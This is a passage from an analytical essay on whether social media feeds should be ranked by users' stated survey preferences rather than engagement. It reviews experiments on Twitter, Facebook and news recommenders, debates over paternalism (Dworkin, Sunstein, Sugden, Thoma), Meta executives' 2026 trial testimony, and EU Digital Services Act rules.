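Milli and colleagues then simulated a third timeline. They sorted each user's tweets by her answers, broke ties at random and kept the top ten. They also tried a variant that subtracted half a point from any tweet hostile to the other political side. A hostile tweet that the user wanted still scored 0.5, above any tweet she was indifferent to, so the deduction changed the order only among tweets to which she had given the same answer.

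| | Newest | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, hostile tweets lose ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Partisanship (0 to 2) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Tweets hostile to the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| User's rating (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

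The timeline built from users' answers was less angry and partisan than the engagement-based one, but slightly more so than the newest tweets. Part of the improvement came from mixing those two lists. Ten tweets picked at random from the combined pool would have averaged about 0.45 for anger and 0.99 for readers' happiness. Ranking by users' answers lowered anger by only about 0.05 but raised happiness to 1.25. People seem to have chosen tweets that made them happy more than they avoided angry ones.

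Ranking by stated preferences reduced partisanship almost entirely by removing tweets from the other side, and reduced hostility almost entirely by removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents made up 34% of political tweets in the engagement-based timeline and 33% in the stated-preference timeline. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the two timelines in how readers felt about either political side.

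These users were better off in the sense that they got what they asked for, but they also heard less from their opponents, which may have left them worse off if being better off includes understanding those opponents. Milli and colleagues suggest that users might welcome civil tweets from the other side if there were more of them, but half of the tweets in the pool were selected by an algorithm that favours anger.

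In the variant, only 17% of political tweets attacked the reader's opponents, and users' ratings didn't fall. The second result depends on the survey having only three possible answers. If a user says yes to a dozen tweets, the platform has to choose which ten to show her, and she may like the hostile ones best even though all twelve have the same rating. If she had rated tweets from 0 to 100, far fewer would have tied, and demoting hostile tweets she liked would have lowered the average rating of her feed.

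The simulation has other limits. The two lists shared 2.35 tweets on average, so the new timeline drew on a pool of about 18 tweets per user and left out only about eight of them. Participants were younger than American Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. Each timeline was a snapshot from a ranker that Twitter, now X, has since changed. Nobody used the new timeline for even a day, and lasting effects can be hard to find. In research that Milli and colleagues cite, changing the ranking on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months did not significantly affect users' dislike of their political opponents.

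The simulated timeline used each person's real answers, but a working feed would have to predict most of them. If the predictions had a correlation of 0.2 with the real answers, ranking by them would achieve very roughly a fifth of the gain, so the average rating in this pool would rise from about 0.52 to about 0.59 instead of 0.89. A platform could recover some of the difference by choosing from hundreds of candidate posts. But several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the same prediction model works better on some subjects than others, giving cats and politics as examples. The audit suggests that platforms most need the answers for political posts.

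### Posts by friends of another race or religion

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023), a study of Facebook, gives a more hopeful impression of what people ask for. It starts from the idea that people favour their own group more when they choose quickly. An algorithm trained on quick choices would then learn a bias its users do not want.

They first tested this in the laboratory by asking 981 people to choose four films from recommendations by strangers. They randomly gave the strangers names that suggested a race and gender. Some participants had fifteen minutes, and the others had five, with a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Participants with fifteen minutes were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name suggested their own group, and rushed participants were 3.1 points more likely. A second experiment with 753 white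 men did not reproduce the pattern. The preference was 0.8 points without the rush and 0.5 with it, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

Agan and colleagues also trained algorithms on these choices. In the first experiment, the algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places above the rest, compared with about one place for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices. In the second, the figures were 3.3 and 1.9. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages many choices, so it can reveal a bias too faint to detect in the choices themselves. That is plausible for the bias in general, but the men's raw choices show no sign that rushing increased it.

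The researchers then studied the real feeds of 662 people in the United States, who shared their Facebook screens over Zoom. Interviewers recorded the first 60 posts, and participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see each post by a person. Among posts that people wanted equally, Facebook placed those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. The ratings hardly differed by race. In a study of 200 users in India, the gap among Hindus and Muslims between friends of the user's own religion and others was 1.11 places.

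Agan and colleagues compared the feed with People You May Know, Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends. Users say they think longer before adding a friend than before reacting to a post, and the tool's rankings showed no detectable bias in either country. This result fits the theory, but the researchers acknowledge that the two rankings differ in many other ways. They also used a different survey question for the tool, asking users how familiar a suggested person was rather than how much they wanted that person as a friend.

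Nobody in the study saw a feed ranked by ratings. The nearest thing is a comparison among the 104 Americans who also showed the interviewers their recent activity:

- Of the ten posts they rated highest, 44.7% came from their own racial group.
- Of the first ten posts in their feeds, 50.5% did.
- Of the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on, 59.9% did.

Ranking by ratings would have changed the author's race for slightly more than one post in 20. Participants might have hidden a racial preference from the interviewer, but that would have required keeping their ratings balanced across dozens of posts. When the researchers asked 50 people about the study's purpose, none mentioned race.

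So ratings pointed away from the user's own group on Facebook and towards it on Twitter. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own party is partly a considered preference, while favouring one's own race may be more automatic. The studies also define groups differently. The Facebook study classifies posts by who the friend is, and a Hindu friend's holiday photographs are much like a Muslim friend's. The Twitter study classifies them by what the message says, and a tweet from the other party often argues for something the reader opposes. Many people would be ashamed to prefer posts by their own race but will openly defend preferring their own party's arguments, so wanting to look good would shift their ratings in the same directions.

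A researcher could separate these explanations by asking people to rate holiday photographs posted by supporters of both parties. If people rated the other side's photographs as highly as their own side's, their objection would be to the message. If they rated the other side's photographs lower, their objection would be to the person posting.

Ranking by considered answers removes the biases that people disown but keeps the ones they endorse. Agan and colleagues would keep clicks as the main signal and use the answers to correct it rather than override it. A platform could use a small survey to learn which kinds of post people click on less than their ratings would suggest, then raise those posts in the ranking to make up the difference. It would not need to know anyone's race or religion.

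### One article chosen in two ways

The audits asked people about posts that another system had chosen, whereas Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built their own recommenders and tested them in an experiment. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to, and trained models to predict both ratings.

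Next, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles. Each then received a recommendation from the other ten, which was either the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, the one the models predicted they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. The main comparison covers 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations would have differed. The ideal recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the actual recommender was more likely to suggest an article about a paternity scandal.

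| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The last four rows are averages on a seven-point scale. People in the ideal group also said they would pay about 19% more for the service. Both kinds of personal recommendation scored better than the random one on every measure.

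This is the strongest evidence for the fifth premise, because the researchers assigned recommendations at random and asked new people a new question. Reading the ideal article made people feel better off but gave them less enjoyment, and someone who counts enjoyment as part of being better off would have to weigh one against the other. Readers also judged for themselves whether they were better off, minutes after a single article, and nobody checked whether the finance tips improved their finances.

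The experiment required everyone to read the recommended article, even if they hadn't chosen it. People on a real feed can skip it, and most would have, since 60% of the ideal group preferred a random article. Suppose that the lowest point on the scale means no benefit, that people who skip an article get none from it, and that willing readers benefit as much as the average participant. The average benefit per recommendation would then be 40% of 2.91, or about 1.16 points, for the ideal article and 52% of 2.20, or about 1.14, for the actual one, so the ideal article's advantage almost disappears. These assumptions are crude, but the calculation shows that a platform can't assume a worthy article will do more good if fewer people open it.

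People's reactions to a single article also don't show how they would react over months. They may welcome one finance article but be tired of the topic by the twentieth. The difference in willingness to use the service again was small, and people's intentions often differ from what they later do.

### Feeds ordered by the user's values

Some recent experiments rank by people's values instead of their ratings of posts. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, a language model labels how strongly each post on X expresses each of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Each user gives the values weights, and a post's score is the sum of each value's weight times its strength in the post. If a user gives caring a weight of 2 and dominance a weight of −1, a post with a strength of 3 for caring and 1 for dominance scores 5.

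In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people saw their own feed in its usual order and reranked to follow their values, and had to say which was which without labels. They could tell the two apart, but it was harder when they had adjusted several values at once. Beyond a certain point, adjusting more values made little difference.

Across 188 feeds, the new orders had almost nothing in common with the old ones, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.06. This statistic is the share of post pairs that kept their order minus the share that reversed, so about 53% of pairs kept their order, compared with an expected 50% in a random shuffle. Letting values fully override behaviour would therefore rearrange nearly the whole feed.

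A user can recognise a feed as their own without being better off with it. The experiments treat recognition as a necessary condition, which is reasonable because a setting with no visible effect can't help anyone. But a user could recognise that a feed was full of caring and still find it dull.

The paper also mentions earlier research in which demoting posts that express anti-democratic attitudes caused no measurable loss of engagement. So ranking by a value doesn't necessarily reduce engagement, at least when it affects a small part of the feed.

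### After two weeks and after two years

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people keep using a feed. Platforms have much better evidence on that, though outsiders usually can't check it. According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), executives care most about retention and would give up a lot of engagement to increase it. A platform could therefore have a commercial reason to use survey answers in ranking even if clicks fell.

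In the evidence that Cunningham and colleagues collected, engagement-based ranking clearly retains users better than showing the newest posts. When researchers gave some users a largely chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological timeline since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. Yet users in the audit by Milli and colleagues wanted the newest tweets almost as much as the ones the algorithm chose, so people can use one feed much more than another while saying they want its posts only slightly more.

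Cunningham and colleagues warn that the ordinary feeds in these experiments used many signals besides predicted engagement. Some of those signals measure quality, and these show how misleading a short test can be.

| What the platform did | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a comparison group after three months |
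| Facebook removed some quality signals for a random group | Views of posts about 0.4% higher after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |

Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In a test that short, YouTube would have seen only the loss and Facebook only the gain. Both examples involve quality scores from staff or software, so they don't show that survey answers would have the same effect. But they suggest that a fall in clicks, such as the one Khambatta and colleagues found, is weak evidence about whether people will stay.

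Cunningham and colleagues conclude that adding surveys about single posts to an engagement-based ranking can increase retention further. This is informed testimony, partly from staff at LinkedIn and Pinterest. It supports giving surveys some weight, but not letting them override behaviour, because the platforms described still rank mainly by engagement. Facebook's experiment with demoting posts that users called bad for the world also suggests that how much weight surveys get matters, since a strong demotion reduced visits and a weaker one did not.

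Meta's 2026 account of its Facebook Reels surveys is also a company claim, and its accuracy figures show only that Meta predicts survey answers better than it used to. They don't measure whether viewers are glad they spent their evening that way. A platform could find that out only by asking them or by observing something else about their lives.

Retention is also an imperfect measure of benefit, since people sometimes return out of habit. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. Either feeds matter less to people's lives than both critics and supporters assume, or ordinary experiments are too small and too short to measure their effect.

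Some platforms reduce their reliance on engagement only for content where it does the most harm. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, and two platforms at the workshop said they also had special rules for political and health content. This fits the Twitter audit, in which users objected to the political tweets the algorithm chose but slightly preferred its other selections.

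*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) likewise argues against replacing behaviour with stated preferences. People know which nachos they prefer but often can't explain why, so the article recommends adding self-reports and signals such as search queries to what algorithms predict. The argument applies more strongly to value questionnaires and written instructions, which require people to describe their tastes in general terms, than to a survey that asks only whether someone wants more posts like this one, which they can answer without explaining why.

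### Judging a survey-ranked feed by survey

Many of these results come from asking people about feeds or articles that a system chose using survey answers. How much this matters depends on how similar the answers used to choose the content are to the answers used to evaluate it.

The simulated Twitter timeline was ranked and scored using the same answers. Suppose users had tapped at random, saying yes 60% of the time, indifferent 30% and no 10%. The average over all tweets would be 0.5, close to the actual figure. The best ten of 18 would average about 0.95, even though the answers contained no information about what users wanted. The simulated timeline's actual score of 0.89 therefore can't show that users would like it. To test that, users would have to rate its tweets again, preferably on another day.

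The findings about anger and hostility are less circular because they come from separate questions. But the same person answered those questions moments before stating a preference, and someone who dislikes a tweet may be quicker to call it angry. Milli and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, which confirmed that the engagement-based timeline was angrier and more partisan than the newest tweets. Applying such labels to the stated-preference timeline would show how much of its calmness depends on readers' impressions.

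Collecting new answers to the same question removes the effect of chance, but not errors that people make consistently. Suppose 70% of viewers say documentaries are worth their time, partly because it sounds respectable, but only 50% would say so after thinking about it. For comedy, both figures are 60%. If a platform raises the share of documentaries in its feed from 20% to 60%, with comedy making up the rest, its survey will show an improvement from 62% to 66% favourable answers, even though the share that viewers would stand by falls from 58% to 54%.

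Khambatta and colleagues avoided the most direct form of the problem by training on one question and testing with others. The questions still overlap, because a person who thinks she ought to read about pensions may also feel she ought to say that it did her good. The drop in enjoyment is reassuring, because participants who merely wanted to praise whatever they considered worthy would probably have claimed to enjoy it too.

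A supporter of survey ranking could judge feeds by retention instead of survey answers. That is also partly circular, because engagement-based rankers are tuned to increase retention, and the proposal to rank by surveys began with doubts about whether behaviour shows what people want. But those doubts are mostly about what people do while scrolling. A decision someone makes beforehand, knowing the options, is much better evidence of what they want.

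A platform could use such decisions in a fairer test. It would randomly assign users to a survey-ranked or an engagement-based feed for several months, and ask both groups about sleep, mood and regret, which neither ranker had used. Everyone would then try both feeds, without labels, and choose one to keep for the next month. If people chose the survey-ranked feed and still preferred it after the month, the fifth premise would have good support. If they praised it in surveys but chose the other, there would be reason to doubt the praise.

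The main obstacle is sample size. Researchers need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in well-being of 0.02 standard deviations. A large platform could easily recruit that many, but outside researchers would need its cooperation.

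## Whether survey-based ranking is paternalistic

The usual objection to overriding behaviour is that it is paternalistic. Suppose a platform ran that long experiment and found that people with the survey-ranked feed slept better and had fewer regrets. The woman who watches outrage clips could accept this result and still object that nobody had asked her. How she spends her evenings is up to her, and a platform that changes her feed for her benefit needs permission as well as good results. According to the sixth premise, it has that permission.

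### Interference, consent and motive

Paternalism, as the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines it, means interfering with a person's choices without her consent, for her own good. A man who hides his sister's cigarettes to protect her lungs is being paternalistic. He isn't if she asked him to hide them, or if he only wants to smoke them himself.

The condition of interference is harder to apply to a feed, because every feed must have some order, and if choosing one were enough, every platform would be interfering with everyone. A better test is what happens when the woman tries to get what she wants. If she looks at 60 posts in an evening, she will still see a clip that the platform moves from 5th place to 20th, but she won't see one it moves to 300th, even though the platform has deleted nothing. It also matters whether she asked for the clip. If she follows the account that made it or searches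 for it by name, a platform that buries it is acting against her request, whereas she loses only a suggestion if the clip came from a stranger.

A survey answer is weak evidence of consent. "Is this post worth your time?" asks for an opinion, but the platform treats the reply as an instruction. Someone who tells her doctor that she drinks too much hasn't asked him to take away her alcohol. To consent, a user would have to know that her answer will change her feed, and roughly how. A line in the terms of service about using feedback to improve the product doesn't tell her that. Most users haven't answered at all, and the platform predicts their answers from those of similar people. Such a prediction may be good evidence of what a user would say, but it can't be consent, just as a bank that is 95% sure a customer would accept a loan still has to ask her.

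The third condition concerns motive, and companies have mixed ones. Mark Zuckerberg told a Los Angeles jury in February 2026 that people who don't have a good experience will stop using the product, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). On Dworkin's definition, a platform that ranks by surveys purely to keep its customers is not being paternalistic. But it seems odd that the same ranking would be paternalistic if a charity ran it and not if a company did. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, points to an alternative definition by Haybron and Alexandrova, who define paternalism as a lack of deference to a person's own views about what is good for her or what she wants. On that definition, a platform can be paternalistic even if its motive is profit. Asking a user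 what was worth her time is less paternalistic than asking whether a post was inspirational, because the second question applies a standard the company chose.

A small survey weight hardly interferes with anyone, since the woman can bring the clips back by continuing to watch them. If a platform silently overrides behaviour altogether for users' benefit, it meets all three conditions for paternalism with many of them. That doesn't make the override wrong, since most people accept seat-belt laws, which are also partly paternalistic. But the platform would have to defend it as worthwhile paternalism, and could not say that it was just giving people what they want.

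### The critic and the defender

A critic could argue that survey-based ranking is paternalistic because the user has little way to contest it. Suppose an adult watches the same kind of clip to the end every night. The company concludes from her survey answer that this is a mistake and changes her feed so that she does it less often. If she keeps looking for the clips, the company discounts that behaviour too. Only another survey answer could show that the company is wrong, and the company decides when to ask. The company is also less accountable to her than a friend who hid her phone, because the friend would have to face her the next morning.

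Survey-based ranking is more paternalistic when a model predicts people's answers. Suppose a model identifies a million people as viewers who would disown outrage clips, and is correct for 70% of them. The other 300,000 lose clips that they watch and would defend. The platform corrects them because they resemble people whose impulses conflict with their reflective preferences, even though they have no such conflict.

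A defender can reply that engagement-based ranking steers the woman too, since she never agreed that finishing one clip would count as a request for ten more. Any ranking has to treat something she does as a sign of what she wants, and the words she chose are a better justification for what it shows her than a pause in her scrolling. Similarly, a good waiter doesn't bring more bread to a diner who has declined it, even if she is looking at the basket.

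This reply shows that clicks deserve no special status, but it doesn't entitle the platform to override them. If the user has consented to neither method, the platform should ask for her consent. She also has more chances to influence an engagement-based feed, because she produces hundreds of behavioural signals in an evening and may see a survey only once a month. She can at least try to change what that feed shows her by acting differently. Under full override, she might have to wait weeks for a question, unless the platform gives her a button to state or withdraw an opinion at any time.

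### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein accept that their approach is paternalistic and call it "libertarian paternalism". It uses nudges, such as defaults and the arrangement of options, to steer people while leaving every option open. It aims to make people better off "as judged by themselves", which is close to what defenders of survey ranking say they want.

Robert Sugden, one of Joe's inventors, challenged this phrase in a paper titled "Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?" A man who says he would like to be healthier and then chooses the cake has made two judgements. Even if he sincerely wants to be healthier, he may not want a cafeteria director to steer him.

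Sunstein replied in 2018 that the phrase covers different situations. Some people already know what they want, and a nudge helps them get it, as a road sign does. Others have a self-control problem, and a nudge helps them overcome it. But sometimes people would be content with either outcome, or the nudge shapes what they prefer. Sunstein conceded that in those situations the designer can't use the phrase to decide which nudge to choose.

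All of these situations occur on feeds. A user who searches for flood warnings knows what she wants, and nobody would call it paternalistic to put the warnings first. A user who has deleted the app twice and says she can't stop scrolling has acknowledged a self-control problem. The woman who gave an outrage clip a low rating has judged the clip, but she hasn't said that she lacks control or wants help. Many other users would probably be content with any of several feeds, as people in the Twitter audit were with both the algorithm's tweets and the newest ones. For these users, the standard "as judged by themselves" doesn't determine which feed to show, so the platform has to decide.

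Sugden's own proposal avoids judging which outcome is better for a person. As Thoma explains it, his *opportunity criterion* counts people as better off whenever they have all their old options and some new ones. He also thinks economists should address their advice to the people affected rather than to a planner who acts for them. For feeds, this approach favours giving users an additional setting and explaining why they might want it. But it gives little guidance on how to order a feed, because a clip in 300th place is still technically available.

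### Mistakes about means

Thoma asks whether economists can measure a person's welfare without paternalism when that person's choices are inconsistent. She calls an approach anti-paternalist if it defers to people's own views of their interests and overrides those views only for the sake of others. Someone can hold this ideal and still admit that people are sometimes wrong about what is good for them, because the ideal can rest on respect for their autonomy or on doubt that outsiders know better.

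Thoma agrees with Sugden that we can't assume people have a complete set of consistent preferences behind their choices. It also doesn't help to ask what someone would want under ideal conditions. If Thoma knew everything, for example, she might have no desire to read or learn, but that has no bearing on whether she should read now. A platform that ranked news by what users would want if they were fully informed might likewise have no reason to show them any.

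Her solution is to defer to people's basic desires about ends, such as enjoying an evening or understanding an election, and to treat their preferences among options as judgements about means, which can be mistaken. She adopts a strict test of a mistake from Douglas Bernheim. The person must have misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with information they had, and must otherwise have chosen differently. Suppose a user overlooks the word "advertisement" under a video and watches it, thinking it is an independent review. Watching it was a mistake only if the user would have skipped it after noticing the word.

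The outrage clips mostly pass this test. The woman knows what the next clip will be like when she watches it, so her viewing is one permissible way of balancing her desires. If her low rating reflects another such balance, Thoma's view implies that there may be no fact about which feed is better for her. Thoma's view is one of the most careful attempts to avoid paternalism, and under it a platform could correct for disguised advertisements but not for a temptation the user understands. To correct for that temptation as well, the platform needs a theory in which giving in to it is an error, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume.

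The test applies to one part of her evening. She may open the app expecting to watch a single clip, although she has stayed for an hour on each of the last thirty nights. That expectation conflicts with what she has every reason to know, and she might not have opened the app without it. But before the first clip starts, the platform can correct the expectation by showing her how long she has been staying, which leaves the decision to her.

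Thoma concedes that her approach still allows "means paternalism", which is helping a person reach her own ends because she is likely to choose the wrong means. She also asks why we should defer to people who are wrong about what is ultimately good for them but not to people who are wrong about how to get it. The answer depends on why we defer. If we defer because outsiders seldom know better, a misread label is an exception, since an outsider can see the mistake. But if people have a right to run their own lives, the platform should point out the label and let the user watch the video.

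### What Meta's executives said under oath

In 2026, juries in several American trials heard claims that Meta had designed its apps to addict children. Meta's executives had to explain when the company should overrule its users.

One dispute was about Instagram filters that mimic cosmetic surgery. *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that 18 experts convened by Meta advised that the filters could harm teenage girls. Meta temporarily disabled them, then decided that removing them altogether was too "paternalistic". It let people use such filters but stopped making its own and did not recommend them. It is unclear from news accounts whether Zuckerberg used that word in court or earlier, though Quartz also quotes him calling an outright ban "overbearing". In a deposition shown to a New Mexico jury, he said that he didn't want to crack down on how people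 express themselves and that he had seen no convincing evidence of harm (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*).

By this standard, banning something is paternalistic but declining to recommend it is not. The distinction is reasonable for a filter, which a user can look for when she wants it. On a feed of recommended videos, however, declining to recommend a clip comes close to removing it. Zuckerberg's compromise would therefore allow a platform to demote clips that users reject in surveys, and anyone who defends the policy on filters would find it hard to object to survey ranking as paternalistic.

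*Zuckerberg on the stand amid claims Meta failed to protect kids online* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg also testified to a "basic assumption" that people will use something more if it is valuable to them. Even if this is true, it doesn't follow that people value whatever they use more, since habit could also increase use. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the plaintiff's lawyer asked whether doing something more can reflect addiction instead. Zuckerberg said it can, but he didn't think this applied to Instagram. The lawyer had also shown jurors internal milestones in which daily use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg denied that they showed an effort to maximise scrolling, and called time spent a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable.

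Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, relied more on users' own judgement when he defined "problematic use" as spending more time on Instagram "than they feel good about", according to Fortune (2026). A company that uses people's feelings about their viewing to decide who has a problem can hardly say that those feelings are irrelevant to ranking. But a user who feels bad about the time she spends on Instagram hasn't said what she wants Instagram to do about it.

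### What people choose when someone offers

The best evidence that people want help with their own behaviour is Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment with phone limits, which Brown cites. In it, 78% of participants kept binding limits, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People therefore still spent nearly two hours a day on their phones, instead of the two and a quarter or so they would have spent otherwise. If the 22 minutes are an average over everyone who could set limits, and the limits changed nothing for people who didn't use them, then the people who used them cut their time by about 28 minutes.

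Most participants wanted to reduce their use moderately and were willing to restrict themselves to do it. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people use digital media more than they would have chosen in advance. But each participant decided whether to have a limit and how strict it should be. The result is good evidence that adults will accept such a tool when offered it, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a company reordering their feeds.

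Instagram had a very different experience with Take a Break, a message it introduced in 2021 suggesting that users stop after a certain time. At a trial in Oakland, lawyers for four states produced an internal document showing that at one point only 1.8% of teenagers used it. KERA News' *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta in child safety* (2026) reports that Mosseri had written in a blog post that more than 90% of the feature's users kept it on. Both figures can be true, since 90% of 1.8% would leave about 1.6% of teenagers with the feature on.

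The gap between 78% and 1.8% doesn't measure how much teenagers and adults differ in wanting help. The experiment's participants had joined a study of phone use, and the researchers presented the limits to them directly. Teenagers on Instagram had to turn on a feature that many may never have noticed. That feature was also a reminder, which is less useful than a limit to someone who knows she will ignore it.

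Meta made Take a Break the default for teenagers in late 2024. George Volichenko, a former employee, testified that his team had earlier argued for turning it on automatically for younger teens but did not get approval. Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*, quotes his explanation that "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable", meaning measures of how long and how often people use Meta's products. This is one witness's account, but if it is accurate, Meta left the choice to teenagers to protect those metrics, and concern about paternalism had little to do with it.

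### Can people tell which algorithm serves them?

Letting people choose between algorithms would avoid the charge of paternalism, but they may not choose well. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested this with lotteries instead of posts, which made it possible to know how good each recommendation was. The analysis covers 284 Americans recruited online in July 2024. After measuring each person's attitude to risk, Schleef had participants pick one lottery per round from a ranked list of ten. Every lottery had some chance of paying $10, $5 or nothing.

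Two algorithms produced the lists. One ranked lotteries by how much the participant would value them, given her attitude to risk. The other also counted the expected payout as a cost to an imaginary platform. If a cautious participant valued a safe lottery worth $5 about as much as a risky one worth $6 on average, the second algorithm would rank the safe one higher because it cost less to provide. Participants did ten rounds with each algorithm, knowing them only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2".

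| | Aligned with the participant | Partly serving the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the top-ranked lottery | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| Average time per choice | 17.9 seconds | 18.1 seconds |

People noticed something, since they relied less on the top of the platform's list, but with that list they still chose lotteries that paid $0.70 less on average. After allowing for their attitudes to risk, the loss was worth about $0.57 per round.

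Schleef then gave each participant $1 and a slider, with no default setting, that controlled their odds of getting each algorithm for ten more rounds. Choosing 50–50 cost nothing, and each percentage point away from that cost two cents. On average, people paid a net $0.14 towards the better algorithm, which raised its chances by seven points. That increase was worth about four cents on the earlier figures, because only one of the ten rounds could pay out. The amount each person paid was also largely unrelated to how much they gained from the better algorithm.

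Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers. The result is a reason for concern, but the experiment's prices make it hard to interpret. For every participant, moving the slider cost more than it could earn, so someone who understood both algorithms perfectly and cared only about money would have paid nothing, however much better one of them was. Some of the apparent insensitivity could therefore come from participants who calculated correctly, although the positive average shows that not everyone did. The labels were also uninformative, whereas a platform could describe what each feed does. On the other hand, a lottery has stated odds, and the value of an evening's viewing is much harder to judge.

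A user's choice between feeds is evidence of which is better for her, and it also gives the platform permission to show her the one she chose. Schleef's result weakens that evidence, but a user who picks the worse feed has still decided for herself, provided that the platform described the options honestly.

### An option or a default?

Most people leave settings alone, whatever they would prefer. This weakens an argument a defender might make, that if most people would choose survey ranking, the platform may as well turn it on for everyone and let the rest switch it off. Suppose that 60% of users would choose a survey-ranked feed if asked, 2% would find the setting on their own, and 5% would switch it off if it were the default.

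| | Users with the survey-ranked feed | Users with a feed they would not have chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Off unless users turn it on | 2% | at least 58% |
| On unless users turn it off | 95% | at least 35% |
| Everyone must choose | 60% | none |

In this example the default does better than the option, but it gives over a third of users a feed they would have refused. Asking everyone does best, though it adds one screen. This result depends partly on how the figures were invented, with everyone answering as they really prefer. Someone who gives an aspirational answer could get a feed she soon dislikes, so the platform should ask again after a few weeks, when she knows what the feed is like.

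People who dismiss the question must still be given some default. We can't infer what it should be from Allcott and colleagues' findings, because people who set their own limits have shown only what they want for themselves. Majority support is a reason to choose one default over another, and a stronger reason when opting out is easier. A default also needs less justification if it changes the feed only slightly, since people who would have refused it lose little.

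### Four ways to arrange it

Platforms could use survey answers in at least four ways, which differ in how much they leave to the user.

| Arrangement | Can she still get the clips? | Has she agreed? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent override | Mostly by searching | No | She can't contest a change she doesn't know about |
| Survey weighting with an opt-out | Yes, but lower in the feed | Only if she knows about it | Few people change settings |
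| A setting she chooses in advance | Yes, if she changes the setting | Yes | Few people use it unless asked |
| Separate feeds | Yes, in the other feed | Yes, by opening one | The tempting feed is one tap away |

Silent override is the hardest to defend. With better predictions, it would wrongly correct fewer people, but users would still not have agreed to it. Weighting with an opt-out is much easier to defend, particularly if a one-sentence notice in the feed tells users about it and the switch is next to the notice.

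A setting chosen in advance comes closest to the limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. The nurse who watches cat videos after night shifts could ask for fewer of them on her days off and as many as she likes after work. She could also decide how hard the setting is to change. If she can lift it instantly, it won't help much when she is tempted. If it lasts until the weekend, the platform will sometimes refuse a request she makes on Thursday because of what she agreed to earlier, which raises Schelling's question about which self to side with. A delay of an hour is a sensible compromise for many people, because it outlasts a passing impulse without holding them to a decision they have reconsidered.

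Separate feeds would let a user open "worth your time" on the train and "most watched" on the sofa. Schleef notes that Bluesky already lets people subscribe to different feeds in a similar way. This approach respects users' choices most fully, but it may do little for someone who wants help with self-control, since people can choose a feed as impulsively as a clip. The platform also has to set a default by deciding which feed opens first. If it opened the last feed each person used, the default would again depend on behaviour.

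Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, and to explain why some count for more than others. A platform covered by the rule would have to disclose that it ranked by predicted survey answers, so it could not lawfully override users' behaviour without telling them. If it offers several ranking options, it must also let users select one and change it at any time, from the part of the interface where the ranking appears. That seems hard to reconcile with an option that locks until the weekend, even if the user asked for it.

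Article 38 goes further for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must offer at least one option for each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to assess such things as someone's interests or behaviour. Predicting a user's survey answers from her behaviour is profiling, and so is predicting her clicks, so the guaranteed option is a feed that uses neither prediction, such as the newest posts from accounts she follows. Neither article entitles her to a feed ranked by what she endorses.

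How a platform offers a feed without profiling affects whether people can really use it. A user who has to choose that feed every time she opens the app has the option in law, but she will usually end up with the platform's default. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court, ruling at first instance in a case brought by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, ordered Meta to make Facebook and Instagram remember the user's choice.

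### Children

Paternalism is a much weaker objection when the user is a child, because adults are responsible for her and nobody expects her to decide everything for herself. This applies to the plaintiff in the Los Angeles case, known as Kaley or by her initials KGM, who said she started using Instagram at nine, although its minimum age is 13. Ortutay reports that Meta and Google were held liable for harm their platforms caused and that she was awarded $6 million in total, but the point about her age holds whether or not the verdict was right.

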